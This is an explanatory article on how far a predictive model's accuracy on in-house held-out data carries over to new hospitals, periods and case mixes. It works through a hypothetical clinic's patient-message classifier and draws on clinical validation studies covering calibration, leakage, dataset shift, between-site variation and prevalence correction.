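# Does accuracy measured on in-house data transfer to deployment conditions?

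## What a test on in-house data measures

Organisations that build or adapt a predictive model usually test it on their own data before deploying it. They hold some labelled cases out of training, run the model on them and count how often it is right. That score is often the main evidence for deciding whether to deploy the model, but it may then be used on cases from another hospital, another year or another kind of user. For decades, medical researchers have re-tested risk models at new hospitals to see whether their accuracy carries over. The question is newer for language models.

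Suppose a clinic wants software that flags urgent messages from its online patient portal so that staff read those first. Its nurses label a collection of messages as urgent or routine. The clinic trains a language model on most of them and holds back 1,000 for testing, half of them urgent. The model classifies 920 of the 1,000 correctly. It flags 460 of the 500 urgent messages and wrongly flags 40 of the 500 routine ones. Should the clinic expect 92% accuracy next month, and should a second clinic that buys the model expect the same?

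Shifa, Ali and Foulger (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients' Message Classifications*, reported 97.5% accuracy at detecting urgency with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on patient messages. They had 280 labelled messages in total for training and testing, all from one health system in Illinois.

### Risk models, fine-tuning and validation

A risk model takes a patient's characteristics, such as age and blood pressure, and returns the probability that the patient has a disease or will have some event. Many are regression equations that researchers fit from scratch. *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning as taking a model already trained on broad data and adjusting its parameters on a smaller set chosen for the task. Although the two kinds of model are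 very different inside, they can be tested in much the same way, because a fine-tuned classifier can also give each case a score, and the user acts on scores above some threshold. Most of the vocabulary that medicine developed for risk models therefore applies to the clinic's message model.

The main distinction in that vocabulary is between internal and external validation. Internal validation tests a model on data from the same source as its training data. The simplest method is to hold back part of the data for testing, as at the clinic. In cross-validation, the developers divide the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, then repeat until each part has been the test set. Bootstrapping repeats the whole model-building process on random resamples of the data to estimate how much the original score overstates the model's performance. External validation uses cases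 from another place or a later period. According to Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, internal validation is about reproducibility and overfitting, while external validation is about transportability, meaning whether a result from one population holds in another.

Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that developers should not call a randomly held-back set "independent", as they sometimes do, because it and the training set come from one dataset, even when no patient appears in both. *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, a 2014 checklist, describes the result of a random split as "two similar but smaller datasets differing only by chance".

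### Ranking, risks and flags

Accuracy is a crude measure. If 2 messages in 100 were urgent, a model that flagged nothing would be 98% accurate but miss every urgent message. Three other measures distinguish between outcomes that accuracy combines.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases. The usual measure is the AUC (also AUROC or c-statistic), the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. If two urgent messages score 0.9 and 0.4 and two routine ones score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four urgent–routine pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75.

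Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The O:E ratio is the number of events observed divided by the number expected, which is the sum of the predicted risks. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 10% risk and 6 have the event, the ratio is 0.6, and the model overestimates risk on average. The calibration slope shows whether predicted risks are too extreme (slope below 1) or too moderate (above 1). It is the slope of the line relating the log-odds of the actual outcome to the predicted log-odds. With a slope of 0.5 and no other bias, a predicted risk of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) corresponds to an actual risk of 75% (odds of 3 to 1), and a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to 25%.

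Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. The clinic's model flagged 500 messages in the test set, 460 of them correctly, so its PPV there is 92%. PPV depends heavily on how common urgent messages are, and they make up half of the test set, which is a high share for an inbox.

A model can rank patients well and still give wrong risks, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every predicted risk doubles the O:E ratio but doesn't change the AUC. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, on 2 million British patients. Their AUCs were almost identical, at 0.771 and 0.776, but the Framingham model overestimated risk. At the customary 20% threshold for treatment, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged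 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, a review from March 2026, warns of the same problem with newer methods, where models with high discrimination may still produce poorly calibrated probabilities in new settings.

In-house testing is weak at catching this fault. According to the 2019 paper, the average predicted risk at internal validation will match the event rate because the model learned that rate from the same source. An O:E ratio near 1 on held-back data is therefore almost automatic. On 24 outside cohorts, a model of COVID-19 mortality had a pooled O:E ratio of 0.65 and a pooled slope of 0.50, although its AUC was a respectable 0.77, according to the 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues.

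### What a random split supports

A score on randomly held-back data estimates only how the model would perform on further cases drawn from the same source in the same way. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the estimate is unbiased if the test cases are a random draw from the population in question and the developers chose the model without any contact with those cases.

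Test data from "the same source" may cover only part of that source. Savage and colleagues graded 2,400 patient messages from Stanford clinics, then excluded those that were ambiguous or needed no response, leaving 1,800. Their 200 test messages therefore represent only clear-cut messages at Stanford. A live inbox would also contain the excluded quarter, and those messages are plausibly the harder ones. Similarly, if the invented clinic picked equal numbers of urgent and routine messages to label, its score measures accuracy on that balanced set, not on the inbox.

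Even when the test data come from the same source, chance affects the measured accuracy. For 920 correct out of 1,000, the standard error is the square root of 0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000, or 0.86 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range of 90.3% to 93.7%. Wilson's formula, which works better when proportions are close to 100%, gives 90.2% to 93.5%. The clinic can therefore say with 95% confidence that its model's accuracy on this source is between about 90% and 93.5%. A smaller test gives a wider range. If Shifa and colleagues had tested on all 280 of their messages, the range around 97.5% would have been about 95% to 99%. They needed some of those messages for training, so their test was smaller and the range wider still.

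These formulas treat every message as an independent draw, but messages from the same patient resemble each other, and the model tends to get them right or wrong together. If each patient contributed four messages and the correlation between errors on them were 0.2, the clinic's margin of 1.7 points would grow to about 2.1.

The calculation needs a different form when the model makes no errors. Suppose the test set contains 60 messages about chest pain and the model flags every one. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of seeing no miss in n messages would be (1 − p) to the power n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. This gives the rule of three, which says that if n tests produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence and for n above 30 or so. For the chest-pain messages that is 5%, or one miss in twenty.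 Drug-safety researchers rely on the rule. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* calculates that 1,250 patients without a liver complication would put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, but n is then the size of the subgroup, so the upper limit is higher. To show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 for chest pain, the clinic would need about 3,000 chest-pain messages and no misses.

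Neither the interval nor the rule of three accounts for a change in where the messages come from, because both use only the number of tests and the number of errors. More test data does not help with this. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model*, tested a triage model on 14,832 visits to a children's emergency department in Korea. With that many cases, chance shifts an accuracy figure by at most 0.8 percentage points in either direction. But the training data came from the same department, so that margin applies only to accuracy there.

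### How internal scores come out too high

Sometimes the score is wrong even for the source the data came from. One cause is overfitting, where a model learns accidents of its training data along with the real pattern. Collins and colleagues measured this effect using records of 20,207 trauma patients. They built models to predict death within 28 days from four real predictors and ten columns of noise, then tested each model on the same data used to build it. The AUC attainable with the full dataset was 0.815, but models built on small samples had apparent AUCs anywhere from 0.7 to nearly 1. The overestimate nearly disappeared with very large samples.

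Researchers hold data back because testing on it exposes this kind of overfitting. But Collins and colleagues prefer bootstrapping for small datasets, because a split leaves too little data to build the model and too little to judge it, and researchers may be tempted to split again until they like the result. They accept that a split may be unavoidable for large neural networks, because rebuilding the model 500 times takes too much computation, but both parts must then be very large.

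The protection weakens when developers use the test set to choose between models. Suppose the clinic trains ten versions, each with a true accuracy of 92%, and reports the one that scores best on the 1,000 held-back messages. If their errors are independent, luck alone will raise the best score to about 93.3% on average. In theory, the problem is worse when each result guides the design of the next model. The possible error after k models and n test cases then grows roughly with the square root of k/n, compared with the square root of (log k)/n for models fixed in advance. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), another textbook, describes the guarantee for such repeated testing as exponentially worse in k.

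Choosing a model's settings on the test set seems to inflate scores less in practice than theory allows. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and compared picking the best of 30 training settings on a separate validation set with picking it on the test set itself. For fine-tuned language models, choosing on the test set raised the score by between 0.2 and 2.8 percentage points and barely changed the ranking of the models. But they tried settings at random, and they acknowledge that a developer who studies each failure on the test set and adjusts the model accordingly could do more harm. Developers can easily avoid the problem by choosing the best model on a development set and keeping the test set for the final comparison, as Savage and colleagues did.

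Leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model during training, can be far more serious. The most common cause is having data from the same person in both the training and test sets. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, examined a public set of 195 voice recordings from 32 people, 24 of them with Parkinson's disease. When they assigned recordings to folds at random, the model's AUC was 0.892. When they kept each person's recordings in the same fold, it was 0.693. The sample is small, so the size of the difference is uncertain (0.09 to 0.33), but its direction is clear. Part of the model's apparent ability to detect Parkinson's came from recognising individual people's voices.

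The same thing happens with fine-tuned models. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, fine-tuned four image models on 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients. Balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rates for the three tumour types) was 0.92 to 0.95 when no patient was in both the training and test sets, and 0.97 to 0.98 when patients overlapped. For one model, overlap cut the apparent error rate from 6.1% to 1.8% and the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.2 points to 0.3. Li and Oluwadare could not tell whether the models recognised individual patients or picked up shared anatomy and scanner settings, but in either case the lower accuracy is the relevant figure for new patients.

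Choices that developers make before they split the data can inflate test results in a subtler way. In a blood-test dataset with 59 people and 22,277 measurements per person, Datta and Miranda Soberanis picked the 50 measurements that best separated patients from healthy controls. The AUC was 0.998 when they picked the measurements using the whole dataset, but 0.711 when they picked them afresh within each training portion. A filter that ignored the diagnoses caused no inflation, so the inflation came from using the test labels.

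These mistakes are common. *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry*, a 2022 review, covered 308 models, of which 233 had some internal validation but only 35 had adequate internal validation. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) reports that in a public brain-scan benchmark, 192 of the 201 test images with a traceable origin came from patients who also had images in the training set. The invented clinic runs the same risk if one patient writes six times about the same wound. It should split its messages by patient before anyone uses the labels to design the model.

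### Three ways the data can change

A clean split repairs the score for the home source. Describing what may differ elsewhere takes a little notation. Write X for the inputs, here the text of a message, and Y for the outcome, here urgent or routine. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and there are two ways to break it up:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

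P(Y | X) is the chance that a message with a given text is urgent. P(X | Y) describes what urgent and routine messages each look like. The three standard kinds of shift differ in which of these parts changes.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | At the message clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y \| X) | More messages come from older patients, but a given text is as likely to be urgent as before |
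| Prevalence shift (label shift) | P(Y) | P(X \| Y) | One message in ten is urgent instead of one in two, but urgent messages read as they did |
| Concept shift | P(Y \| X) | P(X), in the pure case | The clinic starts to treat every new rash as urgent, so the same text now gets a different label |

Prevalence shift can be mistaken for concept shift because, as González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) point out in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, a change in prevalence also alters P(Y | X). Suppose a phrase occurs in 30% of urgent messages and 10% of routine ones. If half of all messages are urgent, a message with the phrase has a 75% chance of being urgent. If one in ten is urgent, the chance is 25%, even though nobody writes or labels messages differently. Prevalence shift changes the odds of urgency by the same factor for every possible message, here a ninefold fall, so someone who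 knows the new prevalence can correct for it. In concept shift, the chance may rise for some messages and fall for others, and finding out which requires newly labelled cases.

Real changes in setting rarely fit one row of the table. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) judge that joint shifts, in which several parts change together, are more common than not in healthcare. They also warn that the same statistical pattern can have different causes that need different remedies. In their invented example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital, where investigators find that the inputs are distributed differently. They reweight the data, the standard correction for covariate shift, but this barely helps because the second hospital's monitoring equipment gives different readings for the same patient. The remedy is to calibrate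 the measurements.

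## How much accuracy changes from one site to another

The best estimates of how much accuracy changes between sites come from medicine, because researchers have tested some medical risk models at dozens of hospitals. The average loss is modest, but results for the same model vary so much between hospitals that the average is a poor estimate for any one of them.

### The average loss

The largest count comes from a registry of cardiovascular risk models at Tufts Medical Center. Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, followed up 1,382 models published between 1990 and early 2015. By March 2017, 58% had no published external validation. Across the published validations, the median AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.77 at development.

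The paper gives the median loss of discrimination as 11.1%, a figure that is easy to misread. Wessler and colleagues measure the change relative to the part of the AUC above 0.5, the level of chance:

change = (validation AUC − development AUC) / (development AUC − 0.5)

A model that starts at 0.77 and loses 11.1% on this scale falls to 0.74. An ordinary 11.1% cut would take it to 0.68.

Their headline figure, that 81% of validations showed lower discrimination than at development, also needs correcting. The paper reports 795 validations with a lower AUC and 352 with an equal or higher one, which makes 69%. The 81% appears to include validations that had no development AUC to compare with. It also conflicts with the paper's quartiles, which show a gain of 2.7% or more in a quarter of the comparisons, so at most 75% could have shown a drop.

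The loss depended on how similar the new patients were to the original ones. Clinicians judged similarity from the recruitment setting, inclusion criteria, treatments, period and length of follow-up. The last column of the table applies each median loss to a model with an AUC of 0.80 at development.

| New population | Comparisons | Median change in discrimination | An AUC of 0.80 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
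| Closely related | 79 | −3.7% | 0.79 |
| Related | 544 | −9.0% | 0.77 |
| Distantly related | 431 | −17.2% | 0.75 |

Even in distantly related populations, about a quarter of the comparisons showed no loss. Another quarter showed a loss of at least 42%, which would reduce an AUC of 0.80 to 0.67 or lower.

These are mostly older regression models, but newer methods show a similar average drop. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies that used machine learning to predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 included a test at a hospital that had contributed no training data, and the AUC there was 0.037 lower on average. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half the cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. Two public American datasets appeared in 83% of the validated studies, so much of this evidence comes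 from moving models between the same few hospitals' records.

Researchers still rarely re-test existing models. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026) covers 1,063 studies, only two of which were devoted solely to validating an existing model.

### The spread around the average

An organisation that adopts a model needs to know how well it will perform at a particular site. In *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a single model's AUC typically varies between settings, using 469 models from the Tufts registry with a total of 1,603 external validations.

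Their method is a random-effects model, which separates two reasons why a model's AUC differs between studies:

observed AUC at a site = the model's mean AUC + site effect + sampling error

Sampling error is the effect of chance, and it shrinks as the study grows. The site effect is the real difference in accuracy between one site and the average site. The standard deviation of site effects is τ (tau), which larger studies do not reduce.

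Estimating τ for one model takes several validations, but 51% of the 469 models had only one. Even with two or three, standard methods often estimate τ as zero, because sampling error alone could explain the differences. Van Leeuwen and colleagues therefore assumed that τ varies from model to model according to a lognormal distribution, and fitted that distribution to all the models together. The fitted distribution has a mean of 0.055 and a standard deviation of 0.015, which puts τ between about 0.03 and 0.09 for 95% of models.

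The range for a new site follows from this. Two things are uncertain: the model's mean AUC, which has a standard error SE, and the new site's distance from that mean, which has standard deviation τ. If they are independent, their variances add up, so the 95% prediction interval is:

mean AUC ± 1.96 × √(SE² + τ²)

Validating at more sites reduces the standard error of the mean accuracy (SE) but not the standard deviation between sites (τ). Suppose τ is 0.055 and each validation has a sampling error of 0.03. After n validations, SE² is (0.03² + 0.055²) / n, so the confidence interval for the mean quickly becomes much narrower than the prediction interval for a new site.

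| Validations | 95% confidence interval for the mean AUC | 95% prediction interval for a new site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.12 | ±0.16 |
| 5 | ±0.05 | ±0.12 |
| 20 | ±0.03 | ±0.11 |
| 100 | ±0.01 | ±0.11 |

Even with unlimited validations, the prediction interval would be ±0.11 (1.96 × 0.055). A model whose mean AUC is known to be exactly 0.75 could therefore have an AUC anywhere from 0.64 to 0.86 at the next hospital. This variation between hospitals creates much more uncertainty than the average loss of 0.03 or 0.04.

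van Leeuwen and colleagues checked the method by predicting each model's next validation from its earlier ones. When they fixed τ at 0.055, close to 95% of the results fell inside the intervals. The standard approach did far worse after a single validation, because it has to set τ to zero. It became reliable only with about five validations, and just 15% of the models had that many.

The formula treats the next site as a random draw from the kinds of site where researchers have already tested models. Variation should be smaller at a hospital very similar to the original, as the results for closely related populations suggest. The value 0.055 also comes from cardiovascular models with a typical AUC of 0.73, and may be wrong for a classifier of patient messages. Even so, the clinic's margin of 1.7 percentage points would need a similar term for differences between sites before it could apply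 elsewhere.

### CRUSADE, validated nine times

The CRUSADE score predicts major bleeding in patients with a common type of heart attack. In its first external validation, in 2010, it had an AUC of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.87). Doctors reading that study might have felt safe expecting an AUC of at least 0.77 at their own hospital.

Eight more validations followed, with AUCs of 0.61, 0.69, 0.51, 0.79, 0.71, 0.60, 0.81 and 0.64. Only two of the eight are inside the first study's confidence interval. Van Leeuwen and colleagues pooled all nine results and put the mean at 0.69 (0.63 to 0.76), so even the upper limit is below 0.77. Their prediction interval for a tenth setting runs from 0.50, which is useless, to 0.89, which is very good.

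A careful reader in 2010 could have done better with a typical value of τ. The first study's sampling error was about 0.026 (half the width of its interval divided by 1.96). That study's site differed from the average site by some unknown amount, and the reader's own hospital would too, so τ² enters twice:

0.82 ± 1.96 × √(0.026² + 0.055² + 0.055²) = 0.82 ± 0.16

The resulting range, 0.66 to 0.98, contains four of the eight later estimates, twice as many as the confidence interval but far short of 95%. The other four remain outside that range even after allowing for sampling error in the later studies.

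The four estimates were missed partly because the first result, 0.82, was high. Mean AUCs in the registry centre on 0.73 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so 0.82 probably partly reflects a favourable site. Adjusting for this lowers the best guess to 0.78 and moves the interval to about 0.64 to 0.92, which puts one of the four missed estimates right on the edge of the interval. The other reason is that CRUSADE's AUC varies unusually widely between sites. Its τ is about 0.09, near the top of the range for all models, and nobody could have known that from one study. The eight comparisons are also not independent tests of the method, because they all start from the same first result.

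### Predicted risks vary more than rankings

Calibration, the match between predicted risks and observed outcomes, is even harder to anticipate at a new site than AUC, and researchers check it less often. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* found calibration results in only 36% of the studies it covered.

The clearest evidence comes from the study that tested the COVID-19 model mentioned earlier. de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, obtained records of about 47,000 hospital patients in 18 countries and tested eight models on them. They could test this one, which uses only age, hypertension and heart disease, in 24 groups of patients, each from one hospital, cohort or country. They calculated prediction intervals for all three measures:

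| Measure | Pooled estimate | 95% prediction interval for a new group |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| O:E ratio | 0.65 | 0.23 to 1.89 |
| Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |

At a new hospital where the model predicts 100 deaths, the actual number could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 189. The calibration slope varies less between hospitals. Its whole interval is below 1, so the predicted risks are too extreme almost everywhere, and a single correction would remove much of that error. The O:E ratio varies too much for a single correction to fix. If the developers multiplied every predicted risk by 0.65 to make the average right, the ratio at a new hospital could still be anywhere from about 0.35 to 2.9.

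Some of the average error may come from how de Jong and colleagues approximated the model's intercept, the constant that sets the overall level of risk. The developers had not published it, so it had to be read from a chart. An error in that approximation would shift the ratio in the same direction in every group, so it does not explain why the ratio varied between groups. Differences in how ill the patients were are a more likely cause, since fewer than 4% died at one Brazilian hospital and 47% at one in China.

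A model with a good average can have the same problem. Another of the eight models had a nearly perfect pooled O:E ratio of 0.96, but its prediction interval was 0.21 to 4.28. The 4C Mortality Score, built on patients from 260 British hospitals, ranked patients most consistently, with an AUC of 0.80 and a prediction interval of 0.72 to 0.86. The prediction interval for its O:E ratio was still 0.21 to 2.39, although this estimate rests on only six groups. De Jong and colleagues concluded that all eight models needed local adjustment before use.

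The patients in that study fell ill before most people were vaccinated, during a fast-changing epidemic, so the ranges may be wider than for a stable disease. But calibration also varied between hospitals in *Deep Learning Artificial Intelligence and Restriction Spectrum Imaging*, a 2026 study of prostate cancer detection from MRI scans. The best models looked well calibrated on the combined data, although their predicted risks were clearly inaccurate at several hospitals.

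### Models that transferred well

Some models do keep their accuracy at new sites. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina developed Sepsis Watch, a neural network that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in emergency patients. At Duke, its AUC was 0.882 at internal validation and 0.943 on patients from a later period. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments of a community health system in Ohio. The AUC at each site was between 0.906 and 0.960, higher than at internal validation. By contrast, the widely used Epic sepsis model had done much worse than expected at an outside hospital.

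The four AUCs have a standard deviation of about 0.023, less than half the typical τ in the Tufts registry. But the departments belong to one health system and share its records and much of its practice, so they are closer to one new setting than to four. The team also included the model's developers. In the Tufts data, the change in discrimination was 9.8 percentage points more favourable in validations published together with the model than in those by unconnected authors, although the difference was smaller and uncertain after adjustment for other factors.

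The model's usefulness also varied between departments with similar AUCs. Valan and colleagues calculated how many sepsis cases it would catch if each department set its alert threshold so that 20% of alerts were correct. It would catch 76% of cases at one department, 71% at another, 61% at a third, and only 27% at the fourth, which had the highest AUC (0.960).

Several multi-site studies from 2026 use leave-one-centre-out validation, a form of cross-validation in which each part is a whole centre. The results differ widely:

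- *Saga* (2026), which predicts whether a patient's cancer will progress within a year, had a mean AUC of 0.849 at left-out centres, with a standard deviation of only 0.021 between them.
- A model of lung cancer deaths at four hospitals, in *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka*, had an AUC of 0.769 on its own training data and 0.753 at left-out hospitals.
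- A model that identifies dialysis patients with errors in their medication records, in *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy*, had an AUC of 0.701 after bootstrap correction. At the four left-out centres it ranged from 0.46 to 0.79, and the pooled calibration slope fell from 0.87 to 0.36.

The dialysis study had only 328 patients, and chance explains some of its spread. It is still a useful warning about internal validation, because the bootstrap had suggested only mild overfitting. Bootstrapping resamples patients from all four centres together, so it cannot measure how well a model performs at a new centre.

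*Early risk stratification of postoperative pneumonia after brain tumor surgery* reports a more conventional test that also went well. Its model, with fixed coefficients, achieved AUCs of 0.853, 0.928 and 0.847 at three outside centres and was well calibrated at each. Studies like these probably understate the variation a buyer would see, because centres that collaborate on a study tend to agree on definitions and data collection. The registry's validations came from many separate teams that had not agreed on these things.

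### Whether a model can ever be "validated"

In their 2023 paper, Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody should call a prediction model "validated". They give three reasons. Patients differ between hospitals, even under the same inclusion criteria. In one study of ovarian tumours, the mean age at the nine largest centres ranged from 43 to 56. Measurements also differ, because hospitals use different equipment and clinicians apply definitions differently. Finally, both patients and measurements change over time. A single external study therefore shows only how a model performs in one place and period. They also object to journals that require external validation in every paper on a new model, because developers may then report whichever setting gave a good result.

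The registry and the COVID-19 study support Van Calster and colleagues' main claim. After CRUSADE's first validation, "validated" would have been a misleading label. But the claim is partly about the word "validated" itself. Van Calster and colleagues accept that good results from tens of varied locations would be important and reassuring, and object only that they would not guarantee success at the next one, which no amount of testing could do. It is more useful to ask how much a model's accuracy varies between sites, which differs greatly between CRUSADE and *Saga*.

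A single external study is still useful when accuracy varies widely between sites. Before anyone has tested a new cardiovascular model elsewhere, the registry's averages suggest an AUC of 0.73 ± 0.17 at a new site, based on the spread between models (0.07) and between sites (0.055). One external study as precise as CRUSADE's first narrows the margin to ±0.14. An unlimited number would narrow it to ±0.11, so the first study achieves about half of the possible improvement.

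The same study is much more informative about the hospital where it took place. There, τ drops out of the calculation because nobody has to guess how that hospital differs from the average. As long as the hospital's patients and practices stay the same, only sampling error remains, which was ±0.05 for CRUSADE. A second clinic considering the message model would therefore learn more from a test on its own messages than from an equally large test at a third clinic. Van Calster and colleagues likewise recommend local validation before a hospital uses any model.

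## When the mix of cases is different

Some of the variation in measured performance between hospitals comes from their mix of patients rather than any fault in the model. If patients are more alike, the AUC falls even when every predicted risk is right. If positive cases are more or less common, the PPV changes, and the predicted risks may become wrong.

### Why similar patients are harder to rank

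Suppose a model sorts patients into three risk groups, and its predicted risks are exactly right at two hospitals. The hospitals differ only in how many patients fall into each group.

| Predicted and actual risk | Patients at hospital A | Patients at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 100 |
| 50% | 200 | 800 |
| 90% | 400 | 100 |
| **AUC** | **0.88** | **0.64** |

At each hospital, 500 of the 1,000 patients have the event, so the AUC compares 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs. Both patients are from the middle group in 160,000 of those pairs at hospital B, but in only 10,000 at hospital A. Their scores are tied, and the AUC counts a tie as half a success. If all of hospital B's patients were in the middle group, the AUC would be 0.5, although no prediction would be wrong.

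Van Calster and colleagues describe a real difference of this sort in the ovarian tumour study mentioned earlier. Every model had a higher AUC at specialist cancer centres (0.90 to 0.95) than at other hospitals (0.85 to 0.93). The patients also differed, with 26% of tumours malignant at the cancer centres and 10% elsewhere. But the raw AUCs cannot show how much of the gap was due to case mix and how much to worse predictions.

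### Separating case mix from a faulty model

Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, proposed benchmark values for telling the two apart. The main one is the model-based AUC, which is the AUC the model would have at the new site if all its predicted risks were correct there. Analysts take each patient's predicted risk and draw an invented outcome with that probability, so that a patient with a 30% risk has the event in 30% of draws. They calculate the AUC from the invented outcomes and repeat the process at least 100 times. The change in AUC then splits into two parts:

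effect of case mix = development AUC − model-based AUC

effect of incorrect predictions = model-based AUC − observed AUC

At hospital B, the model-based and observed AUCs are both 0.64, so case mix explains the whole difference from hospital A. Refitting the model's coefficients on the new site's data gives another benchmark, the best AUC that the same predictors could achieve there.

Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, used simulated patients to show that the raw AUC can fall when a model is still valid and hold steady when it is not. Their model had an AUC of 0.92 at development. When they made the new patients more alike but kept the predictor's true effect the same, the AUC fell to 0.88, about the same as the benchmark, which is the AUC expected if the model is still correct for the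 new patients. When they made the patients more varied and weakened the predictor's effect by a third, the AUC stayed at 0.92, although the benchmark was 0.96. A statistical test based only on the change in AUC flagged a problem in 18% to 39% of the simulations where the predictor's effect was unchanged, but in no more than 3% of those where it was weakened.

The same patterns appear in real data. A model that predicts death after brain injury had an AUC of 0.71 at development and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other studies. In one study the AUC fell to 0.68, and the test based on AUC alone flagged the fall. But the benchmark was 0.69, so the AUC fell because the patients were more alike. In another study the AUC rose slightly to 0.72 and the model passed the test, even though it fit those patients poorly. The benchmark there was 0.77, and refitting the model would have given 0.79.

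Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022) were the first to use the benchmark on a large scale, in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*. They tested 104 models from the Tufts registry on patients from clinical trials, in 158 validations. The median AUC was 0.76 at development and 0.64 in the trials, and the median model-based AUC was 0.68.

Perfectly valid models would have achieved an AUC of 0.68 on those patients. Case mix therefore accounts for the fall from 0.76 to 0.68, and incorrect predictions account for only the remaining 0.04, a third of the total. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that case mix caused about a third of the fall, because they treat 0.68 as the models' own AUC after adjustment for case mix. Gulati and colleagues themselves attribute about half of the fall to case mix. They had a development AUC for just 111 of the 158 validations, so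 subtracting medians gives only a rough answer.

The total fall of 0.12 is much larger than the typical loss in the registry's published validations. Trials admit a narrow range of patients, so case mix probably has a larger effect in them than in an ordinary hospital. The median AUC was 0.67 against a benchmark of 0.69 when the trial patients closely resembled the original ones, and 0.62 against 0.68 when they did not. The benchmarks are almost the same, so the extra loss in less similar patients came mainly from incorrect predictions.

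### When 5% of messages are urgent instead of half

Half the messages in the invented clinic's test set were urgent. Suppose that only 5% of the messages in its live inbox are. On the test set, the model's sensitivity (the share of urgent messages that it flags) and specificity (the share of routine messages that it leaves unflagged) were both 92%. If both stay the same, then in 1,000 live messages the model flags 46 of the 50 urgent ones and wrongly flags 76 of the 950 routine ones. Of the 122 messages it flags, 46 are urgent, so its PPV is 38%, compared with 92% on the test set.

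| Share of messages that are urgent | Flagged per 1,000 | Correctly flagged | PPV | Urgent messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 460 | 92% | 40 |
| 20% | 248 | 184 | 74% | 16 |
| 10% | 164 | 92 | 56% | 8 |
| 5% | 122 | 46 | 38% | 4 |
| 1% | 88 | 9 | 10% | 1 |

Accuracy does not reflect this. The model classifies 46 urgent and 874 routine messages correctly, so it is still right on 920 of 1,000. Accuracy stays at 92% only because sensitivity and specificity happen to be equal. A model with 96% sensitivity and 88% specificity would also score 92% on the balanced test set, but 88.4% on the live inbox.

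A PPV of 38% may still be good enough for this purpose. Staff who read the 122 flagged messages first would see 46 of the 50 urgent ones early, whereas 122 messages picked at random would include about six urgent ones. But the clinic should plan for about six in ten flagged messages to be false alarms, when its test score suggested fewer than one in ten.

### Correcting predicted risks for a new prevalence

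The model's scores also need to change. If π is the share of messages that are urgent, Bayes' theorem gives the odds that a message with a particular text is urgent:

odds of urgent, given the text = [P(text | urgent) / P(text | routine)] × [π / (1 − π)]

Prevalence shift changes only the second bracket. Taking logarithms, and writing logit(p) for log(p / (1 − p)), gives the correction:

new log-odds = old log-odds + logit(new prevalence) − logit(old prevalence)

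If the model scores a message at 0.80, the message's log-odds are 1.39. When prevalence falls from 50% to 5%, the log-odds of the prevalence fall from 0 to −2.94. Adding that change to the message's log-odds gives −1.56, a probability of 0.17.

The correction moves every score by the same amount on the log-odds scale, so it does not change the order of the messages or the AUC. It also does not change the PPV if the clinic keeps flagging the same messages. The correction is useful for setting the threshold. If the clinic wants to flag only messages that are more likely urgent than not, it would now need to require an original score above 0.95 instead of 0.50.

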